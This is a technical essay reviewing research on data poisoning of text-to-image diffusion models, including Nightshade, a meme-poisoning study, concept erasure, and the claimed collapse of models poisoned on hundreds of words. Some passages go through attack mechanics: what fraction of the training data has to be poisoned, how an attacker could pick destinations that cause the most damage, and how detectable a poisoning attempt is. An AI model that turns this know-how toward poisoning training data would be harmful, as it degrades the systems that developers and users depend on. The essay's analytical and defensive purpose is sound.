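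A more serious problem is how the study measured the side effects. It scored each prompt, such as "dog", by how similar the poisoned model's pictures were to the meme, rather than by how much that similarity increased over the clean model's. Ordinary pictures of dogs may already be closer to a drawing of a figure with a face than pictures of trucks are, in which case part of the ranking would exist without any poison. Subtracting the clean model's score for each prompt would fix this.

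The wording of the captions could also explain the results for trucks and airplanes. Every poison caption was "a photo of a cat" and every test prompt was "a photo of a" something, so "a photo of a truck" shares four of its five words with the poison. Training changed the model's response to those words directly. The shared wording can't be the whole explanation, because FID also rose for MSCOCO captions, most of which don't follow the template. But it could still account for much of what happened to trucks, and a prompt such as "truck on a motorway" would have tested this.

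The Nightshade experiments found almost no damage to the average distant word, but here even pictures of trucks came out wrong. This is probably partly because the basic meme attack uses no clean data. A Nightshade update includes tens of thousands of ordinary image-text pairs, which keep correcting how the model draws trucks.

### One clean picture as a repair

The group's remedy for the side effects supports this. They added a single correctly captioned photograph of a dog to the 20 poison samples for "cat" and trained as before. Prompts for dogs then produced dogs, while prompts for cats still produced the meme. Images of airplanes and trucks also returned to normal, although the training set contained no pictures of either. In the worst case, the remedy removed about 82.5 per cent of the increase in FID.

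It weakened the attack somewhat. For the antisemitic caricature, resemblance to the meme fell by 10.92 per cent for "dog" and 5.39 per cent for "cat", averaged over five runs with different dog photographs. The drop for "dog" looks small given that the images changed from meme-like to ordinary dogs, which is another sign that BLIP similarities occupy a narrow range.

A clean picture near the target protected distant concepts, but one far from the target did not protect the rest. In a version of the attack that used cartoon subjects, Wu and colleagues tried the unrelated caption "a photo of a cartoon automobile" for the clean sample, and the attack still affected other prompts. Training an already poisoned model to draw racing cars for that caption did not repair it either.

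The linear picture of cross-attention can reproduce this asymmetry. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the paper. Let c, d and b be the text vectors for "cat", "dog" and "truck", each of length 1. Suppose that the cosine is 0.8 between "cat" and "dog", and 0.5 between "truck" and either animal. A rank-one update that changes the output for "cat" by u then changes the output for "dog" by 0.8u and for "truck" by 0.5u. Now add the condition that the output for "dog" must stay as it was. The smallest update that satisfies both demands is

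ΔW = u·pᵀ / ‖p‖², with p = c − 0.8d

Here p is the part of the "cat" vector that "dog" does not share. "Cat" still receives the full change and "dog" receives none. "Truck" receives (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.36, or 28 per cent, down from 50 per cent, even though the condition did not involve trucks. If the clean picture shows a truck instead, the shift for "dog" falls only from 80 to 73 per cent by the same calculation.

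Training on a clean dog picture forces the model to tie the meme to features that distinguish cats from dogs, and trucks have few of those features, so the meme barely spreads to them. Training on a clean truck picture allows a much coarser distinction that groups dogs with cats, so the meme still spreads to dogs. The calculation also suggests why the attack weakens. In the example, the update that spares "dog" has to be two-thirds larger to have the same effect on "cat", so a training run of fixed length may not complete it.

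The repair shows that the spread can be avoided even when the model is taught a false meaning for "cat". It depends on whether the training data also contain examples of what the false meaning does not apply to.

### Pictures compared with text vectors

Wu's group considered comparing text embeddings but decided to compare pictures instead. Shan and colleagues sorted concepts by text-embedding distance alone. Neither paper tests both predictors or publishes the numbers others would need to do so.

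Text-embedding distance takes only one pass through the text encoder for each word. The picture measure needs 100 generated images for each concept, or 200,000 for a list as long as the Chicago group's. But it reflects what the denoiser has learned as well as the text embedding it receives. For example, 100 generated paintings show whether the model can imitate a particular painter, which can't be determined from his text vector alone.

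The two measures probably agree for most pairs of words. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) compared prompts with different modifiers and found that the CLIP distance between two prompts corresponded to the visual difference between their images. Distances from a separate sentence encoder corresponded less well, probably because the image generator was trained with CLIP. The four concepts in the meme study are unlikely to show which measure predicts the spread better, since a text encoder would presumably also place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck".

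Other pairs would separate them:

- "Cubism" and "a painting by Picasso" should produce similar pictures, although Shan and colleagues describe such prompts as far apart in text-embedding space. The high failure rates for artists' names therefore favour the picture measure, but nobody has calculated it for those names.
- A lime and a tennis ball look alike, but people rarely describe them in the same terms. If poisoning one damages the other, text-embedding distance would miss it.
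- "Summer" and "winter" appear in similar captions and produce very different landscapes. Here text-embedding distance would predict more damage than the pictures do.

Even if the picture measure clearly predicted the spread best, that would not show what causes it. The paper's abstract presents conceptual similarity as an important factor behind the side effects. But the basic attack never trains on ordinary pictures of cats, dogs or trucks, so their resemblance cannot affect the weights directly. It must be a proxy for something inside the model, such as shared components or nearby text vectors.

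A measure that looks inside the denoiser might get nearer to the cause. Liu and Soatto (2024), in *Conjuring Semantic Similarity*, give the denoiser the same noisy latent with two different prompts and compare its predictions at each step. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out constants, their distance is

D(a, b) = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(a)) − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(b))‖² ]

where half of the noisy latents come from generating prompt a and half from generating prompt b. This needs neither BLIP nor finished pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results correlated with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, though less strongly than those of text encoders built for that task. The method was not designed for poisoning, but someone could calculate D on a clean model, poison one concept, and check whether D, BLIP similarity or text-embedding distance best predicts the damage.

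Such a test would have to keep the text encoder fixed, or the distances would change during the attack. Chen and Zhu trained a model on 100 dirty-label samples modelled on Nightshade, with "dog" as the targeted word, and found that the text vectors for prompts about cats moved further than those for neutral prompts. That could not happen in the Chicago group's Stable Diffusion models, because their text encoders were frozen.

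The test should also vary the destination concept, which none of these measures includes. The meme study poisoned "cat" with 20 samples each time and changed only the meme, so the words and the distances between them were the same in every run. FID still rose by anywhere from 4 to 51 points. Some memes may require a larger change to the model, which then affects more of its other output.

Wu and colleagues came close to testing this when they looked for a "shortcut". They had BLIP write a caption for each meme and used the main concept in it as the target, so that the model had less to unlearn. Five samples then produced a close likeness, and FID rose by at most 3.8 points. Adding a clean picture of a cartoon dog now reduced the output's resemblance to the antisemitic caricature by only 1.66 per cent, compared with 5.39 per cent before. The lower FID is partly due to using 5 samples instead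 of 20, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing a target that was already close to the meme.

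## Concept erasure: damage to neighbours without any poison

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a living artist's style. Developers use it to address copyright, privacy or safety complaints because it costs far less than retraining. Like poisoning, it changes what the denoiser does with a word, and it often damages the images produced for other words too. Researchers can repeat it hundreds of times, so it offers far more data on which concepts are damaged together than the poisoning experiments do.

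Most methods redirect the erased concept to a replacement, which plays the part of the destination concept. *SELECT* (2025) gives a general form of the aim, which is to find the change Δ to the weights W that minimises

D(f_{W+Δ}(c), f_W(a)) + λ·D(f_{W+Δ}(R), f_W(R))

Here f is the model's behaviour, D measures the difference between two behaviours, c is the erased concept, a is the replacement and R is a set of other concepts, often called the retain set. The left-hand term makes the model treat c as it used to treat a. The term weighted by λ keeps the concepts in R as they were. AdvUnlearn, for example, fills R with general captions from MSCOCO, which may not include the neighbours most at risk.

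### Which neighbours suffer most

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing one concept, such as "cat", also damages others, such as "lion". The test covered more than 100 concepts. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, wrote at least 10 prompts for each concept and generated 10 images per prompt. They then used CLIP to check whether each image showed the concept in its prompt.

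The table gives the percentage of images of related concepts that CLIP still recognised, for the three methods that erased their targets most thoroughly. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is the mean share of the original score lost across the three methods.

| Kind of neighbour | Example (erased → tested) | Original model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler | Mean share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
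| Similar-looking objects | cat → tiger | 85.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 23% |
| Things that form a pair | lock → key | 88.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 27% |
| Members of one category | goldfish → guppy | 92.1 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 36.7 | 41% |
| Artists with similar styles | Degas → Cassatt | 69.0 | 49.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 | 52% |

Artists lost the largest share of their score, and members of one category lost the most percentage points. The paper calls this second group "subset-superset", although most of its pairs, such as crocodile and alligator, are siblings. Each row is an average over only 8 to 15 erased concepts, and the rows use different concepts, so small gaps between rows mean little.

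The artist result fits the Nightshade finding that poisoning a style also spoils prompts naming its painters. That Nightshade experiment had no clean baseline, and the result here suggests that this matters, because CLIP failed to recognise the right artist in 31 per cent of the original model's images. The two tests use CLIP differently, so subtracting 31 points from the Nightshade figures would not correct them.

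The damage depends as much on the erasure method as on the kind of neighbour. In Amara and colleagues' "cat" test, Receler, which trains against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back, reduced the share of recognisable tigers from 100 to 27 per cent and of lynxes from 94 to 12. AdvUnlearn left tigers at 99 per cent. Every method left houses and hot-air balloons at 100.

Even for one method and one target, the concepts closest to the target are not always damaged most. AdvUnlearn reduced "tabby" from 99 to 19 per cent but "kitten" only from 100 to 87. "Lynx" fell further than "kitten", from 94 to 74, although a kitten is a cat and most people don't mean a lynx when they say "cat".

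Recognition scores also don't capture some of the harm. After editing with UCE, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, recognition of similar-looking objects fell only slightly, from 85.0 to 82.7 per cent. But on images of concepts related to "cat", the score for freedom from visible distortions fell from 87.7 to 72.4, according to a model trained to predict human ratings. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images also preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's. The attack success rate doesn't measure this loss of image quality either.

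### Distant concepts that still break

To see where the damage stops, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, chose 25 concepts in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased each concept in turn and generated 500 images of every concept from each edited model. An image classifier counted an image as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses. They defined the effect of erasing concept e on concept j as

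Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j)

where G₀ and G_e are the shares of correct images before and after the edit. The result is a map of which concepts damage which.

Most strong effects were on concepts in the same group as the erased one. Erasing "English springer" worsened images of other dog breeds and left most vehicles and instruments unchanged. But images of "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church bell) and "oboe" got worse no matter which concept Bui and colleagues erased, including "Taylor Swift" and "Van Gogh". The original model had drawn bell cotes and oboes correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent for the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector".

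A likely reason is that the model barely draws a weakly learned concept correctly to begin with. A small change to the weights may leave a school bus slightly worse but still obviously a school bus, while the same change turns a barely recognisable oboe into some other instrument. If so, distance from the erased concept would predict how much a word changes, but not how much it can change before its images become unrecognisable. A test that uses only houses and balloons as distant concepts would miss such failures, and the Nightshade average for distant words could miss them too.

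The map is also asymmetric, since erasing one concept can damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first. No ordinary distance can reproduce this, because the distance from "dog" to "puppy" equals the distance from "puppy" to "dog". The picture-based BLIP similarity in the meme study has the same limitation. A better predictor would combine closeness with a measure of how well the model has learned the concept at risk.

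Very aggressive erasure harms distant concepts on average. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the original model's scores set to 100. STEREO reduced the score for neighbouring concepts to 18.0 and the score for unrelated concepts to 70.8. With UCE, these scores were 88.6 and 99.3, but it erased its targets less reliably.

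### Text, pictures or activations?

The largest comparison of predictors gives no clear winner between text and visual similarity. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, took 100 famous people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes. They erased each one with three methods, which required 900 edited models, and then generated images of every other member of its set. They compared the damage with four kinds of similarity:

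- between CLIP text embeddings
- between images, using a vision network called DINO
- between the generator's internal activations
- between lists of attributes, such as a person's occupation

None of the four predicted any measure of damage well across all three sets and all three methods. In one of the better cases, CLIP text similarity had a correlation of −0.278 with the change in DINO's image vectors over 9,900 pairs of scenes, so it accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation. A non-linear regression using several variables did no better than the best single measure.

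Activation similarity was the strongest predictor of damage. With one method, SPARE, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five worst damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The rate was lower for people and dog breeds. With another method, MUNBa, the rate was barely above chance overall.

These weak correlations are consistent with the steep fall with distance in the Nightshade table. Benitez Pereira and colleagues chose concepts that resemble one another, while Shan and colleagues compared near-synonyms with words from across the vocabulary. Distance may separate "puppy" from "teapot" very well but be a poor guide to which of 99 other dog breeds will be damaged. Measurement noise also lowers the correlations, because there were only four images per concept and a programming error gave the before and after images of people and scenes different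 random seeds.

A few examples can easily make a rule look stronger than it is. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) had language models rank ten concepts by their relevance to "Formula 1 car". Higher-ranked concepts changed more after erasure, and more capable language models produced rankings that matched the damage better. But ten neighbours of one target are too few to establish a general predictor. In *I-CARE*, erasing "giant schnauzer" did the most damage to the four breeds most similar to it by DINO, a closer match than the overall correlations would suggest.

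The pairs tested by Amara and colleagues are evidence against a purely visual explanation. For example, erasing "lock" with MACE reduced the share of recognisable keys from 98 to 50 per cent, although a key does not look like a lock. Locks and keys do appear together in captions and scenes, which fits the shared-context account of why "cubism" poison affects "Picasso".

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the denoiser. They recorded cross-attention activations for many prompts about a target, halfway through generation. Their overlap score, κ̂, is the share of those activations that lie close to an activation from a neighbouring concept, where "close" means within the target's own median internal distance. For STEREO, which erased all five targets almost completely, more overlap went with worse damage:

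| Erased concept | Overlap κ̂ | Neighbours preserved (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

The ranking is perfect, but the relationship is far from linear. From castle to cat, the overlap rises by 0.50 with a further loss of 4 points, while from cat to dog it rises by 0.12 with a further loss of 26. In a further test of five other targets, the rank correlation for STEREO was −0.7. Each erased concept also has only one score, which can indicate that erasing "dog" is riskier than erasing "castle" but not whether "puppy" or "wolf" will be damaged more.

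Their experiment on FLUX, a newer image generator that uses a text encoder called T5, is more informative about text distance. The same kind of overlap test found no overlap between targets and neighbours in T5's text space. Erasing "dog", "cat" or "castle" nevertheless reduced neighbours' scores to between 36 and 41, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95. Selective damage therefore does not require overlap in the text encoder, and the denoiser evidently adds connections of its own. Distance might still matter, since "puppy" could be the nearest word to "dog" in T5's space without their regions overlapping.

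### What carries over to poisoning

Some erasure methods closely resemble poisoning in form. Amara and colleagues describe one that trains the model on the erased concept's prompt paired with images of the replacement, which is almost the same as dirty-label poisoning. This kind of erasure and a short poisoned update should work in much the same way, since both use gradient descent to associate a word with the wrong images.

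The sizes of the effects carry over to poisoning much less well. Receler and STEREO search for any wording that might still produce the target and suppress that too. Nightshade does not do this, so Receler and STEREO probably damage neighbours more than a similarly effective poison would. Poisoning also has no loss term that protects a chosen list of concepts. The nearest equivalent is the clean data in the same training run, which protects whatever concepts appear in it.

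An *I-CARE* experiment on a single scene shows how much that protection matters. The researchers used SPARE to replace "football field" with the moon and varied only the retain set. The figures are changes in CLIP alignment score, on a scale of 100.

| Tested scene | Standard retain set | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor basketball court | −13.0 | +0.1 | −15.9 |
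| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Ocean | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The average loss for the four courts ranges from 0.5 to 15.4 points, although the distances between the concepts are the same in every column. This is the clearest evidence that distance shows which concepts are at risk, while the other training data determine how badly they are damaged. It agrees with the meme study, where one clean picture of a dog stopped the spread from "cat". However, the evidence comes from only one target and one method, tested on ten scenes.

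Protecting neighbours can weaken the intended change. When Amara and colleagues added more relatives of "cat" to the retain set, cats began to reappear, just as the clean dog picture weakened the meme attack. The football field did not recover in this way, so the cost is not inevitable. Wang and colleagues argue that some conflict is unavoidable when concepts overlap, and derive the bound

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

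where ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, γ is the average shift in activations for other concepts, κ is the true overlap that κ̂ estimates, and L limits how sharply the output can change with the activations. The bound applies however the model came to lose the concept, so in principle it covers poisoning. But a small ε means that no prompt at all brings the concept back, and Nightshade's tests do not establish that. The proof also needs an extra regularity assumption, because a region that makes up most of "dog" could still be a tiny part of everything else the model draws.

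The football-field result supports the idea that a Nightshade-style update would damage rare neighbours most. In a random update of 100,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetic, most nouns would each have fewer than 40 clean captions, compared with 200 poison samples aimed at a neighbouring word. Common neighbours would have hundreds of clean captions. If the images still exist, grouping the words in the Nightshade distance table by frequency would test this without training another model.

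The destination concept should matter too. Bui and colleagues found that redirecting a concept to a close relative, such as one spaniel to another, did the least harm to other concepts while still erasing the target. Unrelated destinations did about as much harm as an empty prompt. If poisoning works the same way, turning dogs into cats should damage fewer other concepts than turning hats into bananas, and an attacker who wanted to damage as many concepts as possible would choose an unrelated destination.

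## Poisoning hundreds of words at once: the original result

If many artists use Nightshade independently, one model may be trained on poison samples for many unrelated words. Shan and colleagues first tested two attacks together, using 100 poison samples to target "dog", with "cat" as the destination concept, and another 100 to target "fantasy art", with "impressionism" as the destination. When a prompt contained both phrases, Stable Diffusion XL drew a cat in a style resembling impressionism, so both attacks worked in the same image.

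Poisoning hundreds of words at once also damaged the model's output for prompts with no obvious connection to any of them. The paper's abstract makes the original claim of general collapse, which is that a "moderate number" of attacks can leave a model unable to generate images for any prompt.

### Scores and sample pictures

The researchers drew nouns at random from the training data and made 100 Nightshade samples for each. They added these to the data used to update Stable Diffusion XL. They then used the updated model to generate 20,000 images from MSCOCO captions, and computed the images' CLIP alignment score and FID. They repeated the test with the model they trained from scratch.

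| Poisoned concepts | Stable Diffusion XL: alignment | Stable Diffusion XL: FID | From scratch: alignment | From scratch: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not given | not given | 0.22 | 44.2 |

The paper gives two baselines. AttnGAN, a text-to-image model from 2017 with an older design, has an alignment score of 0.26 and an FID of 35.5. A model that outputs random Gaussian noise has an alignment score of 0.20 and an FID of 49.4.

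Stable Diffusion XL falls below AttnGAN on both measures at 250 poisoned concepts and comes close to the noise baseline at 500. The model trained from scratch deteriorates more slowly. It falls just below AttnGAN at 500 concepts, and at 1,000 it still scores slightly better than Stable Diffusion XL does at 500.

Shan and colleagues also published pictures that Stable Diffusion XL generated for three untargeted prompts: "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". The pictures became noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts, and at 500 to 1,000 they looked like random noise.

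"Seashell" is the most informative of the three because it lies far from most other concepts in the text encoder's space. A two-dimensional plot of the word vectors shows this. The plot uses principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. Projection can move points closer together but not farther apart, so a word that is isolated in the plot is also isolated in the full space. However, the paper doesn't give the distance from "seashell" to the nearest targeted noun. "A person" and "a painting" are weaker tests because a random list of several hundred nouns probably includes several kinds of people and some words about art.

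The proposed explanation is that the model first generates coarse features, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and then refines them into a particular animal. Poisoning one concept might slightly damage the coarse features that many concepts share. Poisoning "fantasy art", for instance, might make all artwork a little worse, and the damage from poisoning hundreds of concepts could add up and ruin the model.

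The measurements by distance don't confirm this or rule it out, because Shan and colleagues rounded them to whole percentages. If each attack raised the failure rate for distant words by only 0.1 percentage points, the table would not show it, but 250 attacks would add 25 points.

A more direct test would use the poisoned model for the early, noisiest steps of image generation and the clean model for the rest, then reverse the order. Damage to coarse features should matter most in the early steps. Shan and colleagues say they reproduced the collapse under a variety of conditions, which they don't list, and that they don't fully understand its cause. In the laboratory's 2024 follow-up, Ding and colleagues still call the effect "unexpected (and unexplained)" before proposing that it occurs when the training data become too hard to learn.

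### How much of the data was poison

Each concept adds 100 poison samples, so for n concepts and N clean pairs the poison fraction is

f = 100n / (100n + N)

For the model trained from scratch, N is one million. For Stable Diffusion XL, it is either 100,000 or 50,000, since the paper's main text and appendix disagree. The poison fractions are therefore:

| Poisoned concepts | Poison samples | Stable Diffusion XL, 100,000 clean pairs | Stable Diffusion XL, 50,000 clean pairs | From scratch |
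|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 17% | 1.0% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 67% | 9.1% |

The paper opens by contrasting Nightshade with older attacks that need poison samples "approaching 20%" of the training set. The contrast is fair for a single concept, where a hundred samples are enough, but not for the collapse of Stable Diffusion XL, which took at least 20 per cent and possibly 33. The introduction states the older requirement as a ratio of poison to clean samples, and by that measure the figures for 250 concepts are even higher, at 25 or 50 per cent.

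At 100 concepts, Stable Diffusion XL stays under the 20 per cent mark whichever number of clean pairs is correct. Its output is clearly worse than before, but it still scores better than AttnGAN on both measures.

The older requirement also depends on the kind of attack. For image classifiers, Shan and colleagues cite at least 5 per cent for backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present, and 20 per cent for indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy. The 20 per cent figure is the relevant one here because general collapse resembles an indiscriminate attack. The model trained from scratch performed worse than AttnGAN with about a quarter of that proportion.

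So if "moderate" refers to the poisoned share of the data, the result for the model trained from scratch supports the word better. If it refers only to the number of targeted words, as the abstract's wording suggests, Stable Diffusion XL is the better example, with 250 concepts against 500. But the count of 250 understates the effort, because poisoning those words meant adding 25,000 altered images to an update with at most 100,000 clean ones.

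The damage can't depend only on the poison fraction. At about 9 per cent poison, the model trained from scratch has 1,000 poisoned concepts and its alignment score has fallen by 0.09. Stable Diffusion XL reaches the same fraction with 100 poisoned concepts, assuming 100,000 clean pairs, and its score has fallen by only 0.06. FID rises by 27.0 points for the first model and 13.5 for the second. This supports the claim that spreading poison over many concepts is especially harmful, but the comparison is confounded because Stable Diffusion XL had already trained on hundreds of millions of images, while the other model had trained only on the poisoned dataset.

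### Damage to targeted words and their neighbours

MSCOCO captions describe everyday scenes, and the researchers do not say that they removed captions containing poisoned nouns. Some of the measured damage could therefore come from words that were targeted directly.

Direct hits are probably a small part of the total if every noun was equally likely to become a target. LAION-Aesthetic contains 22,833 valid English words, so 250 targets make up about 1.1 per cent of them, or slightly more if only nouns count. A caption with four different nouns would then have about a 4 per cent chance of containing a target, or about 8 per cent with 500 targets. The share could be much larger if the researchers drew common nouns more often than rare ones, or if the draw included a word as common as "man".

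Bleed-through is a bigger problem for the interpretation. In the Nightshade measurements by distance, a targeted concept had on average 18 neighbours within a distance of 6 and 70 within a distance of 9, out of about 2,000 concepts. Suppose that the 250 targets came from a similar vocabulary. The average untargeted word would then have

250 × 18 / 2,000 ≈ 2.3

targets within a distance of 6, and nearly 9 within a distance of 9. If words were spread evenly, only about one in ten would have no target within 6, and almost none would have no target within 9.

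The same table gives a rough idea of the damage to expect. With 100 samples, each attack did as much harm as making about 21 of the 2,000 untargeted concepts fail every time. If the effects of n attacks are independent, the expected failure rate for an untargeted word is about

1 − e^(−21n/2,000)

This comes to 65 per cent for 100 targets, 93 per cent for 250 and over 99 per cent for 500. The estimate does not appear in the paper and is probably too high. Words cluster in the text encoder's space, so some have many neighbours and others few. Most randomly chosen nouns are also rare, and may lie far from the common words in MSCOCO captions.

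Even so, the estimate shows that ordinary bleed-through from hundreds of poisoned words could ruin most prompts without damaging shared coarse features. The falling alignment scores are therefore not evidence of a separate mechanism.

The noise-like pictures are harder to explain this way, because when Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept, prompts for its neighbours mostly produced recognisable pictures of something else. Overlapping attacks might produce noise if a word has nine targeted neighbours and each pulls it towards a different concept. But "seashell" has few neighbours, so it should have been among the last words affected. If its nearest target was more than 9 away, its collapse would be evidence of damage beyond bleed-through, though only from one word in one model.

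To separate the two effects, researchers could group untargeted prompts by their distance from the nearest target and by the number of targets within a distance of 9, then measure the failure rate in each group. Damage to shared features should cause failures even in prompts far from every target.

### The score for random noise

An FID of 49.4 looks far too low for pure noise, and the formula for FID shows why. If m and C are the mean and covariance of the features that a network called Inception extracts from the generated images, and m_r and C_r are those for the real ones, then

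FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C·C_r)^(1/2))

Noise should produce features unlike those of photographs, which makes the first term large. Those features should also vary little from one noise image to the next, which makes C small and leaves most of C_r uncancelled in the second term.

Published values also support this. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), the paper that introduced FID, trained an early image generator called DCGAN on photographs of bedrooms. Its best scores were 57.5 with one training method and 70.4 with another. The paper also shows faces from a generator, with scores from 13 to 500. FIDs measured against different photograph collections are not strictly comparable, but a generator trained to draw bedrooms should not score worse than a model that draws nothing.

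In the meme study by Wu, Yu and colleagues, which used MSCOCO itself for comparison, the worst poisoned model had an FID of 91.9, although it produced meme-like drawings rather than noise. They generated only 2,000 images, and small samples push FID up, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Still, the difference in sample size is unlikely to explain why recognisable drawings scored so much worse than noise.

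FID does respond to noise in general. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* showed that the score rose as more Gaussian noise was blended into photographs of faces. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) found the same with COCO-Stuff, a version of the MSCOCO photographs with extra labels.

Noise can be designed to get a low FID. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) adjusted random pixels over 100 steps until each image had nearly the same Inception features as a real photograph. The results still looked like noise but scored 9.94 against one image collection and 1.05 against another. A model that outputs plain Gaussian noise makes no such adjustment, so this result does not explain the baseline of 49.4.

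The error could be in the noise figure alone or in the whole FID column. The clean score of 15.0 suggests the low end of the scale is normal, since Orgad and colleagues obtained 12.67 for an unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. If only the noise figure is wrong and its true value is much higher, Stable Diffusion XL with 500 poisoned concepts is far from noise by this measure.

That would change what the result means. An alignment score of 0.21 means the images barely match their captions, but an FID of 47.4, on a normal scale, could mean many of the images still resemble photographs of something. A model that mostly draws the wrong things might produce both scores, even if some prompts, including the three in the published pictures, give only noise. If the researchers computed the whole FID column in an unusual way, the rise from 15.0 to 47.4 still shows growing damage, but the comparison with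 AttnGAN holds only if they scored that model in the same way.

FID can also rise when every image is sharp. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* replaced a quarter, then half, then three-quarters of a set of face photographs with ordinary photographs of other subjects, and FID rose at each step. Hundreds of swapped concepts could raise FID in a similar way, by filling a batch of MSCOCO images with objects that everyday photographs rarely contain.

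The alignment score supports the claim of collapse better than FID does, because both models' scores fall most of the way from the score for clean output to the score for noise. But a low alignment score could mean either a clear picture of the wrong thing or a picture of nothing recognizable. Human ratings would distinguish the two, but Shan and colleagues collected them only for attacks on single concepts.

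### Comparisons the experiment lacks

The collapse experiment changes several things at once. A model with 500 poisoned concepts has more targeted words than one with 100, but it has also trained on five times as many poison samples, and altered images make up a larger share of its training data. Because every concept receives exactly 100 samples, the scores can't show which of these differences caused the damage.

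The most useful missing experiment would aim the same amount of poison at fewer concepts, such as 25,000 samples at ten words instead of 250. If the model collapsed just as badly, the number of targeted words would not be the cause. The paper's single-concept tests can't settle this because they use at most 1,000 samples. It would also help to test the same total spread over 1,000 concepts, with 25 samples each.

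The paper also doesn't report a run that replaced the poison with an equal number of clean pairs. Continued training can make a model worse even when the data are harmless, particularly if the new images are of lower quality than the earlier ones. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion XL on a curated internal dataset, whereas the update used random pairs from LAION-5B. The paper doesn't make clear whether the "clean" model in its table is the original or one updated on clean data.

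The measurements by distance partly fill this gap. After an update with 300 samples aimed at one concept, distant words failed only 6 per cent of the time, so the update itself did not ruin the model. It might still account for a few points of FID, and no equivalent test exists for an update with another 25,000 images. The missing control is slightly different for the model trained from scratch. Its clean version was already trained on the same million clean pairs, so the control would add 50,000 ordinary images.

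The image alterations could also harm the model, regardless of the captions. The altered images' latents may differ from those of ordinary photographs in ways that a denoiser would learn when such images make up a fifth or more of its training data. Captioning the same images with the destination concept would test this, because the captions would then roughly match the latents. Training on dirty-label poison would test the opposite case, with false associations but ordinary images.

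Neither table has error bars, and the paper does not report how many random sets of nouns the researchers tried. The steady decline in both models is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but some sets of 250 nouns could be much more harmful than others.

It is also unclear whether clean training would repair a collapsed model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a single concept in Stable Diffusion 2 and then continued training on up to 200,000 clean pairs, the attack weakened but remained effective. They did not report this test for a model with hundreds of poisoned concepts. If general performance recovered quickly while the targeted words stayed corrupted, the collapse would matter much less to developers.

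### Small updates and full training runs

One reason to take the Stable Diffusion XL result seriously is that developers build on existing models. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours and cost about $600,000. Shan and colleagues point out that companies such as NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI instead train public models further on data for their own uses. Some platforms sell this kind of training as a service. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a study from outside the Chicago laboratory, describes Stable Diffusion itself as a model that is updated iteratively.

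A small company with a specialised product could plausibly update its model on 50,000 to 100,000 new images, perhaps from only a few sites. If it scraped 100,000 images from a site for illustrators where one image in five contained Nightshade, 20 per cent of the new training data would be poisoned, even if no attacker knew about the update. The paper gives no dataset sizes for the commercial updates it mentions, so it is unclear how common this situation is.

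A small update also makes the attack easier to notice. Shan and colleagues tested whether developers could find poison by looking for sudden increases in word frequency. They concluded that this was difficult, because 300 poison samples changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30 per cent in their from-scratch setting. In a random update of 100,000 pairs, however, most nouns would appear in fewer than 40 clean captions, so 100 poison samples would more than triple their counts. A developer who compared word counts with those in a larger dataset might notice 250 such jumps, although a specialised collection could have unusual word counts without being poisoned.

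For large developers, the model trained from scratch is the more relevant case. When 500 concepts were poisoned, its training data contained one poison sample for every 20 clean ones. Keeping that ratio in a training set of 600 million pairs would take 30 million poison samples, or 60,000 for each concept. According to the paper, poisoning even 1 per cent of such a dataset is far from realistic for an attacker without special resources.

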